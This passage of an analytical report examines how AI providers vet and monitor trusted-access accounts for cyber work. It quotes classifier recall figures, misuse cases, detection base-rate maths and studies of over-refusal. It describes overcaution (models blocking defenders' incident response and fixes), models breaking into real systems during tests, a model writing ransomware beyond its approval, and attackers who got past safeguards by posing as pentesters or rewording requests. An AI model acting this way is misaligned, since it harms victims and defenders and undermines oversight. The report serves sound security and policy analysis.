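Anthropic ties each approval to one organisation's identifier. Someone who switches to a personal workspace gets the ordinary blocks again, and a team that uses several organisation accounts needs approval for each. This is inconvenient, but it limits how many accounts have looser safeguards and makes them easier to monitor.

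Anthropic also warned that its safeguards were "still maturing" and might block legitimate work. Approved users can report such a block through a form, and Anthropic's staff review it. These reports help the company find where its classifiers are too strict, but not misuse that the classifiers missed, because an attacker who gets an answer has no reason to report it.

### How much the monitors catch

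OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports recall for the topic classifier and safety reasoner working together:

| What the system checked | Recall in biology | Recall in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

Overall, the system missed about one cyber case in five and about one biology case in nineteen. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but one likely reason is that harmful cyber requests look more like defenders' everyday work.

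The overall figure presumably counts a case as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. In that case, checking the prompts as well as the answers added five percentage points in biology but less than one in cybersecurity. If the two checks had missed unrelated cases, the combined recall in cybersecurity would have been about 95%:

1 − (1 − 0.749) × (1 − 0.798) ≈ 0.949

The actual figure of 80.6% suggests that both checks tended to miss the same cyber cases. A third check of the same kind might therefore add little, and OpenAI may gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as the account's history.

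OpenAI built the test from difficult material, including borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real use, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the system to identify, and artificial examples of behaviour that the company had not seen in practice. Biology and cybersecurity specialists checked the examples, as did OpenAI employees. OpenAI found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well with both GPT-5.6 and Astra as it had with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a system card for GPT-6 Cyber among its recent updates but none for GPT-6.2 Astra, so these results may not describe monitoring of the company's newest flagship.

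The test does not show that OpenAI would catch 80.6% of approved users who turn to crime. It probably under-represents easy cases, which would make the figure too low as an estimate of ordinary detection. But investigators can contribute only misuse that somebody has noticed, and the most successful misusers may go unnoticed. OpenAI also does not report separate results for approved accounts. On those accounts, the permissive configuration changes what the system should block, and a skilled professional knows how to make an attack sound like legitimate work.

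The chances of detecting repeated harmful requests are not independent, because a person who finds wording that evades detection will use it again. If they were independent, at 80.6% per request, someone who made three requests would escape notice less than 1% of the time.

OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker's effort would rise rapidly if each exchange needed a new jailbreak. This argument is reasonable for ordinary accounts but weaker for approved ones, because approval already allows many of the steps and the attacker would need a jailbreak only for the few still blocked.

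OpenAI also reported recall for GPT-5.6 without a false positive rate, the share of legitimate activity that a detector wrongly flags. Both are needed to judge a detector's performance. The company did report that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. But "potentially harmful" activity can include legitimate requests from defenders, so the safeguards did not necessarily prevent ten times as much misuse. OpenAI acknowledged the extra friction and let users in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

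An outside test in biology shows the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent Astra a mixture of requests that it thought a model should refuse and harmless ones. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

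Outside testers have also repeatedly found ways around such safeguards, including some that worked across many cyber tasks. OpenAI pointed out that it had given testers information that real attackers lack, such as the wording of its policies and live feedback from the classifiers. It worked to reproduce and block the methods they reported, and it runs a 24-hour response team to deal with new ones. For Astra, four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that helped with exploit development, and it added protections against them.

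*GPT-6 Astra the System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concluded that anyone determined to jailbreak Astra would succeed, and that OpenAI was relying on outside monitoring to catch them. This may be too pessimistic about the model's refusals, which do slow attackers down. But it is largely accurate for approved accounts. Their users can already get exploits that the provider would block for anyone else, so stopping misuse depends mainly on someone noticing it.

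## What do known cases show about how misuse is found?

Providers have found some misuse through their own monitoring. In other cases, the first sign came from a journalist's source, a rival AI company or researchers who came across an attacker's files. The best-documented cases do not involve accounts known to have passed vetting for restricted cyber capabilities, but they show how long misuse can continue and what tends to reveal it.

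| Case | Means of access | Vetted account? | First to notice | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked espionage, 2025 | Claude Code, with users posing as security testers | Not known to be | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's access and a guessed location | No | Unclear; a source told Bloomberg | Two weeks when reported, and continuing |
| Data thieves, 2026 | An API key stolen from a victim | Not known to be | Not disclosed | About three weeks on one key |
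| Hacktivist, spring 2026 | Several stolen API keys | Not known to be | Not disclosed | A month |
| Virus research platform, May 2026 | Resellers and false accounts | No | A classifier at Anthropic | Unclear; back within days of a ban |
| CyberXero, 2026 | Claude Code, account type unknown | Not known to be | Outside researchers | More than two months, and continuing |

### Outsiders reach Mythos Preview

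On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private Discord channel gained access to the restricted model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this on 21 April, citing documents and an anonymous source. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The title of Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) notes that the group had the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

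One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where the model was by combining that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports more specifically that they guessed the model's web address.

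Authorisation in the supplier's environment apparently failed. Knowing a model's address should not be enough to use it, and a contractor's access for one job should not extend to a restricted model. A hardware key would not necessarily have stopped a contractor with a valid login. Anthropic's careful choice of partners didn't help, since the group came in through one of its suppliers.

The group used Mythos regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. It avoided cyberattacks and stuck to harmless tasks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. A monitor looking for exploits would therefore have had little to flag. To catch the group, Anthropic or its supplier would have needed to notice that the users were unauthorized, for example from connections through unfamiliar networks or activity that didn't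 match the contractor's job.

It is unclear whether either company had noticed the activity before Bloomberg's report. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment, as quoted in *Misuse of Anthropic's Mythos Vulnerability Detector Exposes Platforms to Cybersecurity Risk* (Kachwala, 2026). This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the problem from outside. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the activity had spread to its core systems. The April coverage doesn't establish when the group lost access.

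David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 or so companies in the programme, making a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have the model. The likelihood of a leak is a reasonable inference from those numbers, but the claim about China is a guess. The Discord group's success shows that one supplier's environment was weak, but it doesn't show who else got in.

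### Attacks run on stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several attackers in its cyber cases used API keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers.

One group consisted of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The affiliates stole API keys for AI services as well as customer records from their victims' systems. They used one of those keys for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. One affiliate also used the key to work on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

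Three weeks is a long time for attackers this fast. In another of their intrusions, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. A provider that noticed such a key within a day could still be too late to protect several victims.

The hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) operated for longer. This French-speaking attacker searched public software packages for API keys that developers had left exposed, then ran a month-long campaign relying entirely on the keys that worked. The targets were European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14.

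Both cases began with a failure to protect the customer's key. Anthropic's authentication then accepted the key because it was valid. The hacktivist also switched between keys to blend the malicious requests in with the rightful owners' traffic. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing and something to resell, but concealment may matter more, because the provider's records attribute the attack to an innocent customer.

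A customer can sometimes see this more easily than the provider. If a company uses Claude only to summarise invoices, requests to attack a retail chain should stand out in its logs, and a large increase in its bill should lead it to investigate. Anthropic does not say in its case studies whether any of the owners noticed, or why the attackers' use stopped after three weeks or a month. These figures therefore measure how long the attackers used the keys, not how long Anthropic took to detect the misuse.

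#### An attempt to reach an unreleased model

Another criminal, a Russian speaker who had previously targeted hotel booking and financial companies, wanted a better model as well as free computing. The attacker tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its credentials, then used the supplier's API keys to keep attacking the supplier and other targets. The attacker also tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

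The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed, according to Anthropic. The Discord group, which included a contractor, had reached Mythos Preview with just a good guess. An outsider's technical skill may matter less than whether they know someone who already has partial access.

Anthropic also warned that groups seek access to restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. It gave no example of an attacker who had succeeded through such a programme, but approved accounts are a known target.

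### Attackers who posed as testers

In the espionage campaign of 2025, operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the coding tool Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators, who did not depend on stolen keys, told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were running defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work by itself, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a law firm's summary.

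MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, adds that the operators divided the attack into separate tasks and gave Claude invented roles. The main control that failed was therefore Claude's trained judgement about which requests to refuse. Claude had only the operators' claim that the targets had agreed to the tests.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at Anthropic had checked the claim. The operators made it to the model, not to a reviewer who could check a company register. The campaign took place in September 2025, months before OpenAI's Trusted Access pilot and Project Glasswing. It was therefore not a failure of vetting for restricted cyber access, but it shows what an attacker might say in an application.

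*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic's own threat intelligence team found the campaign. The company banned the accounts and added ways to flag similar attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). Its monitoring ended the operation, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

#### CyberXero's exposed files

A year later, a much less sophisticated attacker was still using the same excuse. A security firm gave the name CyberXero to this Russian-speaking criminal, who breaks into organisations and sells the access. The attacker told Claude Code that it was taking part in an "authorized pentest on my own infrastructure", according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026). The real targets included Ukrainian energy companies and thousands of websites around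 the world.

In one automated run, the attacker's tools scanned 4,708 targets and confirmed administrator access to 429 websites. The wider campaign took more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations.

The security firm SOCRadar discovered the campaign because the attacker had left a working folder open to the internet. The folder contained attack tools, stolen data and logs of the AI sessions. The campaign had been running since at least July 2026, and SOCRadar described it as ongoing when it published its findings in early October. Anthropic may or may not have noticed the campaign by then, but its controls had not stopped it.

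The discovery depended on the attacker carelessly leaving the folder open. A more careful criminal would not have made this mistake, so outside researchers are probably more likely to find careless attackers than careful ones.

#### Genuine skills and a genuine career

Some attackers would not need to invent a professional background. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as computing undergraduates in Hunan. One had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive security job at QiAnXin, another security company.

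The group's automated research into network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in one month. The group tested exploits on copies of the products in a laboratory, as a legitimate researcher would, but also tried to use exploits against the same kinds of equipment at government organisations. Its members' skills and work experience could have looked respectable in an application.

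One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, it shows that a record of reporting security flaws doesn't rule out crime, even against the company that received the report.

### What first gives misuse away

Anthropic's September report gives more detail on how the company first learned of influence campaigns than on how it first learned of cyber cases. It describes nine operations that used Claude to spread covert propaganda or manipulate public debate. Two investigations began with outside tips, one from a group that tracks Russia's Wagner organisation and the other from OpenAI, which had seen a banned user return to its service. Anthropic attributed the other seven discoveries to its own detection systems or investigations.

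This is encouraging, but the cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new and could not include operations that nobody noticed. The main cyber case studies also don't identify the first clue. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed explanation would help the next attacker avoid the same mistake, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether automated monitoring, human investigators or victims first noticed the misuse.

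In some cases, the useful evidence was outside the provider's systems. A French advertising agency was running about 70 fake news sites with Claude's help. Investigators saw signs of coordination when several sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. In a cyber case, the outside evidence might be a victim's server logs, which show the effects of an attack whose prompts looked routine. Providers need a quick way to receive such evidence from victims and other companies.

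#### A blocked request that led to a larger discovery

The clearest account of automated monitoring describes a case from May 2026, in which Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The proposed research would have given the virus new or stronger properties, which could help scientists design treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

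Although the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform's developers used resellers and false accounts, and built a system to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

In this case, the block helped reveal the misuse as well as hinder it. But if a provider loosens the blocks on an account approved for trusted access, that account will produce fewer refusals that might attract an investigator's attention.

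Banning the accounts did not stop the operator, who regained access within days and was soon developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, so it withheld their names.

#### Evidence already in the provider's records

A different kind of incident shows that evidence can go unnoticed for some time in a provider's own files. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its models broke into real systems during a cyber test. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts two days later and found that Claude models had also broken into the systems of three organisations. One model had reached a production database, another had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems,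 and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that by September Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet, or about one test per 120 million transcripts. No user was misusing these models, so this is not evidence about the monitoring of approved accounts. But Anthropic ran the tests and had the transcripts, and it still looked only after a rival's announcement prompted it to.

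The search shows that a provider can find rare events once it knows what to look for. Live monitoring is harder because the provider has to recognise a problem before anyone has described it. It would make sense for providers to search old activity again whenever they learn of a new kind of misuse, especially on approved accounts, which have much less activity to search.

### The lack of public cases involving approved accounts

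None of these reports identifies a misuser as an approved member of Trusted Access for Cyber (including Daybreak) or the Cyber Verification Program. But the reports rarely state what kind of access an account had, so some misusers may have been approved members.

Anthropic says its cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. During the period the cases cover, the Cyber Verification Program loosened safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for approved customers, so the case studies could include an approved account without the reader knowing. Most of the attackers probably had ordinary or stolen access, since many used false accounts and other people's API keys. But some of the stolen keys might have belonged to approved customers, which Anthropic does not address.

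Both providers could settle the matter by publishing how many approved accounts they have restricted for misuse, even if the number is zero. They could count account thefts separately from deliberate abuse without naming anyone.

#### Precedents from conventional hacking tools

Sellers of conventional hacking tools have had similar problems with the people they vetted. Brute Ratel is a commercial program that security teams use to simulate attacks, and its developer, Chetan Nayak, checked customers before selling them a licence. In July 2022, researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported that attackers were using it. Nayak said a customer's disgruntled employee had leaked the licence in that case. The security firm AdvIntel found that former members of the Conti ransomware gang were also obtaining licences by setting up fake American companies to pass the checks.

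Both a malicious insider and sham firms had thus enabled misuse of Brute Ratel within about two years of its release. Outside researchers found the attack, and Nayak could identify the leaked licence because the program put the licensee's name in the files it generated. He revoked it, but customers run Brute Ratel on their own computers, where he can't watch what they do. AI providers have an advantage because they run the model themselves and can cut off an account during an attack.

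People with trusted security jobs have also turned to crime. In 2025, US prosecutors charged an incident-response manager at the security company Sygnia and a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint with carrying out ransomware attacks. Both men pleaded guilty that December. They had attacked several American companies in 2023, roughly two years before they were charged, and one victim paid about $1.2 million.

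Both men worked at real security companies, which is the sort of evidence a vetting team wants to see. Two cases are too few to estimate how common such behaviour is among the many thousands of people in the profession. But they show that a provider with enough approved users should expect a few to misuse their access, and that conventional investigators may take years to catch them.

### What Anthropic's statement on Fable and Mythos supports

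In its September report, Anthropic wrote that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos" in its cyber investigations. The company said safeguards on those models had greatly reduced the models' ability to help with harmful cyber tasks.

The statement is reasonable evidence that the attackers who were caught were mostly using other models. Fable is publicly available, so criminals could easily have tried it. But they may have had little reason to persist, because they were already stealing data and finding zero-days with the help of weaker models.

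It is much weaker evidence about Mythos, which only a limited group could use at the time. Suppose that 200 organisations have access to a model, roughly the number in Project Glasswing after its June expansion. If each has the same independent chance of misuse, the probability that the provider finds no case at all is:

P(no case found) = (1 − m × r)ⁿ

Here m is the chance that an organisation's access is misused, r is the chance that the provider detects the misuse, and n is the number of organisations. If m is 1% and n is 200, the expected number of organisations with misused access is two. A provider that detects 80% of misuse would have a 20% chance of finding none. If it detects 20%, that chance rises to 67%.

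These values of m and r are invented for illustration, and nobody outside Anthropic can replace them with measured ones. A company with no misuse on Mythos could truthfully publish the same sentence as one that had missed every case.

The Discord group's access to Mythos was unauthorised but apparently not malicious, so it does not contradict the statement. The September report does not discuss that access. The statement came before October, when the Cyber Verification Program began offering Mythos models to vetted applicants, so it provides no evidence about how those users have behaved.

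Anthropic could make its next statement more informative by reporting how many approved accounts it examined and how thoroughly. It could also ask trusted testers to imitate malicious users on approved accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and publish the share of testers the team caught. A report of no misuse would be much more reassuring if the team had caught nearly all the testers.

#### The distillation case

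Anthropic found that misusers had not used Fable or Mythos models, with one exception that involved distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. This is common and legitimate when the developer has permission, but Anthropic objects to covert campaigns that copy a model's abilities without permission.

The exception appears to be Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, since this is the only distillation case where the report mentions Fable. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu wanted to collect examples of strong cyber work. Its researchers turned public vulnerability data into capture-the-flag exercises and needed a leading model to solve them.

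Zhipu's employees first tried Fable, but its cyber safeguards interfered so much that they switched to another American company's best model to solve the exercises and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic reported that they chose those models specifically because they considered the safeguards weaker. In an earlier campaign against Opus 4.8, Zhipu had rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Anthropic does not describe any of Zhipu's accounts as vetted, and it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

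In May, Anthropic discovered a bird flu researcher who had spent several weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers blocked the riskiest work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the models provided mostly clerical help.

Both cases support the claim that safeguards can push misusers towards other models, including a competitor's. However, Zhipu left Fable because of its blocks on cyber work, which providers loosen for approved accounts. Someone who gained control of such an account would have much less reason to switch models.

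## Why is malicious cyber work hard to tell from authorised work?

A penetration tester and an intruder can type the same commands. Only the tester has the system owner's permission, but that permission is given outside the conversation, so a monitor that reads only requests and answers can't determine which of them is using the model. The problem is worst on approved accounts, because their users request exploits as part of their jobs.

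### How well the permission argument holds up

Testers and attackers use the same commands for most individual steps. Anthropic classes breaking in, gaining higher privileges and moving from machine to machine as high-risk because testers do the same to imitate attackers. It also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques it prohibits, such as evading security software. Whole operations are less alike, since a test normally ends with a report to the system's owner and a ransomware attack ends with a demand for money.

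Permission also has limits. A client may hire a firm to attack its online shop but not its payroll system, so the same tester can go from legitimate work to trespassing within an hour. Vetting can establish that someone is a genuine professional, but not that a particular action is within the agreed scope.

An attacker can claim to have permission just as easily as an authorised user can. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, a paper from the security laboratory Irregular, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) compared two requests to collect files that might contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then clear a day of logs. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other only because their introductions differed. The researchers concluded that a request alone is not a reliable guide to the user's intent.

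Claiming permission can make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Removing the mention of authorisation from the same tasks lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim probably caused most of the difference. One possible reason is that people trying to jailbreak a model often pose as security researchers. The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

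Those models were too restrictive with honest students, while Claude was too permissive with the spies who posed as testers in 2025. Both errors are easy to make when honest and dishonest users send the same request.

AppSec Santa, a one-person security research practice, reported a single anecdote in which Claude Code's response changed after the provider had better evidence than the user's word. Its researcher asked Claude Code to explain malware that looked for the login tokens of AI coding tools, and Claude Code refused. The researcher applied to the Cyber Verification Program at noon and had approval by 3:27 that afternoon. Claude Code then gave a full technical answer to essentially the same question.

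### Evidence that separates the two

The content of a request can't prove that the user has permission, but it can indicate how likely misuse is. Linder and colleagues had experts rate requests while ignoring each request's stated purpose. The experts considered how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much skill it would take, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users would ask for it.

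For example, administrators often need a script to start automatically when someone logs in to Windows. Far fewer need the equivalent on a Cisco network device, where an intruder would also be harder to detect. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, although a standard catalogue of attack techniques puts both under the same heading. A few requests are clearly malicious even without context, such as the paper's example of making a hospital's emergency power depend on whether a particular user's account is still active.

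Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rarity is weak evidence of malicious activity, because plenty of honest administrative work is also rare. A user's actions over a whole job can reveal more.

| Evidence | Typical of authorised work | Typical of an intrusion | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named targets | Systems belonging to one client | Many unrelated organisations | Bug hunters test many companies, and a spy may want only one |
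| Proof of scope | Written permission that the owner can confirm | A bare claim of permission | Documents can be forgeries, and genuine testers can stray |
| Handling of data | A small sample as proof, then deletion | Bulk copying and sorting for sale | Some tests simulate a large theft with dummy data |
| Concealment | Hiding from the client's defenders but keeping full records for the client | Destroying logs that investigators would need | Early in a job, both may simply look like evasion |
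| Extortion | None | Threats, ransom notes and negotiation | Spies and people who sell access may never make a demand |

The most conclusive evidence, such as a ransom note, tends to come last, when the attacker has usually already taken the data. The choice of targets can reveal an attacker much sooner. In the CyberXero case, a monitor could have compared the attacker's cover story with the addresses under attack and found the contradiction without having to infer motive.

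When someone asks for an exploit and tries it only on a local test server, there is no outside target or stolen data to indicate malicious work. The user can still take the finished code elsewhere.

### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare enough. Suppose a provider has 20,000 approved accounts, and thieves or malicious users control 10 of them, or 0.05%. A detector with 90% recall checks every account once and flags 9 of the 10. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 200 innocent accounts, so only about 4% of its alerts are correct.

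The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

share of alerts that are right = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is the recall, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. In the example:

(0.9 × 0.0005) / (0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.043

The false positive rate makes an enormous difference:

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
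|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | About 2 | About 82% |
| 1% | 9 | About 200 | About 4% |
| 30% | 9 | About 6,000 | About 0.15% |

A false positive rate of 30% is plausible if the detector only recognises offensive cyber content, since many approved users produce it every day. Better recall would hardly help, because even if a detector with a 1% false positive rate caught all ten misused accounts, they would make up less than 5% of the accounts it flagged.

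A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would make the alerts useful, but it is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, the provider would need to check about 30,000 innocent accounts without a single false alarm, and the example has fewer than 20,000.

This argument comes from intrusion detection, the automated search of a computer system's records for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only about 2% of its alarms would be real if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are.

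Axelsson also cited studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, 96% of the alarms are false.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the same reasoning to users, which is closer to an AI provider's problem. So few users are hackers that a user flagged by a good detection system may still be more likely to be innocent than guilty. The paper analyses policies of waiting before responding to an alert. An AI provider could also wait for more evidence, but by then an approved user may already have the exploit.

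Public figures are too incomplete to do this calculation for real approved accounts, but one figure for ordinary use gives a sense of scale. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cited Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's cyber, biology and chemistry safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. If they triggered in 5% of sessions, and one session in 10,000 involved serious misuse, at most 0.2% of the interrupted sessions would involve serious misuse. That rate might be acceptable for blocking requests, since Fable 5 passes a blocked request to a less capable model and the user may still get an answer, but it would be far too low to justify closing accounts.

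#### How vetting changes the calculation

Suppose that 100 of the 20,000 accounts would be malicious without vetting, and that vetting replaces 90 of them with honest users. The provider then has far less misuse to find, but each alert is also less likely to be correct. With a 1% false positive rate, about 31% of alerts would be correct without vetting, compared with 4% with it.

Suspicious-looking content is also normal on vetted accounts. An exploit request that may stand out on a student's account is routine for a penetration tester. The same detector will therefore have a higher false positive rate on vetted accounts.

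An alert should multiply the odds of misuse by the recall divided by the false positive rate. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it multiplies the odds by 90. With the same recall and a 30% false positive rate, it only triples them, from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 670, so the provider learns very little from the alert.

On the other hand, vetting makes each alert easier to investigate. The provider has the user's name, a description of their work and often their employer. It can ask the organisation whether the activity was part of an approved test, which it can't do with an anonymous account.

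### What wrong blocks cost defenders

The Hugging Face incident also showed that wrongly blocking requests can hinder defenders. Staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the blocks to safeguards that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identified the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

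Anthropic classes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign uses of Fable 5, so by that standard the model should have helped. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials referenced in it, inside the company.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, wrote that the switch delayed the response. The delay was probably not disastrous, because Hugging Face still completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. But Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, whereas a hospital under attack would be unlikely to have one ready, and applying for trusted access during an incident could take days. Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare their own model in advance, and added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

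The student competition provides the best measurements of how often this happens. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 12.2% of the requests, although every one came from a legitimate defender. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. It also varied greatly between tasks:

| Defensive task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
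| System hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The study also counted vague advice as a refusal and used text patterns to identify it, which may have inflated the totals. The differences between tasks are more informative. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. A classifier that used a request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than one that used only attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation. The models seemed to refuse requests that resembled attacks, which hurts defenders most when they are responding to an attack.

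Practitioners describe similar frustrations with newer models. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were building. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, so this looks like another false positive. The engineer could have applied for verification but objected to the wait, the identity check and the loss of any exemption from data retention.

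When an AI tool refuses to help with exploit work, a defender may be unable to tell whether a flaw is a real problem. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explained in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that researchers can rarely confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent vulnerability may be unreachable in practice or depend on an unusual configuration. The article also reported complaints that verified users could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

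Some companies have responded by using several models. TechTarget described a laboratory exercise at the security firm ExtraHop in which many models refused to investigate attacks on a named Windows flaw. Most completed the same investigation when staff described it as unusual network behaviour, but one major model refused every version. The new description helped the defenders, but it also shows how much a content filter can depend on wording. Cisco Talos recommends measuring how often a model refuses and keeping a fallback that the organisation controls.

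Criminals can mostly avoid these controls when an open-weight model without safeguards can do the work, which is a common complaint about the controls. They are affected more at the frontier, where using a weaker model means giving up some capability.

Models also comply with harmful requests they should refuse. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* found that most leading models refused dangerously few harmful requests when working as agents on offensive tasks. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described both kinds of error on one account. Claude Code blocked a question about configuration options in Git, a common programming tool. After Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work, the model wrote ransomware, which the approval expressly excluded.

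#### How providers have replied

Anthropic does not dispute that it blocks legitimate work. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made its safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was already working to reduce unnecessary blocks.

Three weeks later, Anthropic made the blocking stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. Every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The restriction therefore hindered defenders while withholding little from attackers, though it may have helped to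 end the US export controls that had taken the model offline.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is also less reassuring for security teams than for other customers. Most people never ask about exploits, so the average across all sessions could be low even if the few who do are interrupted often.

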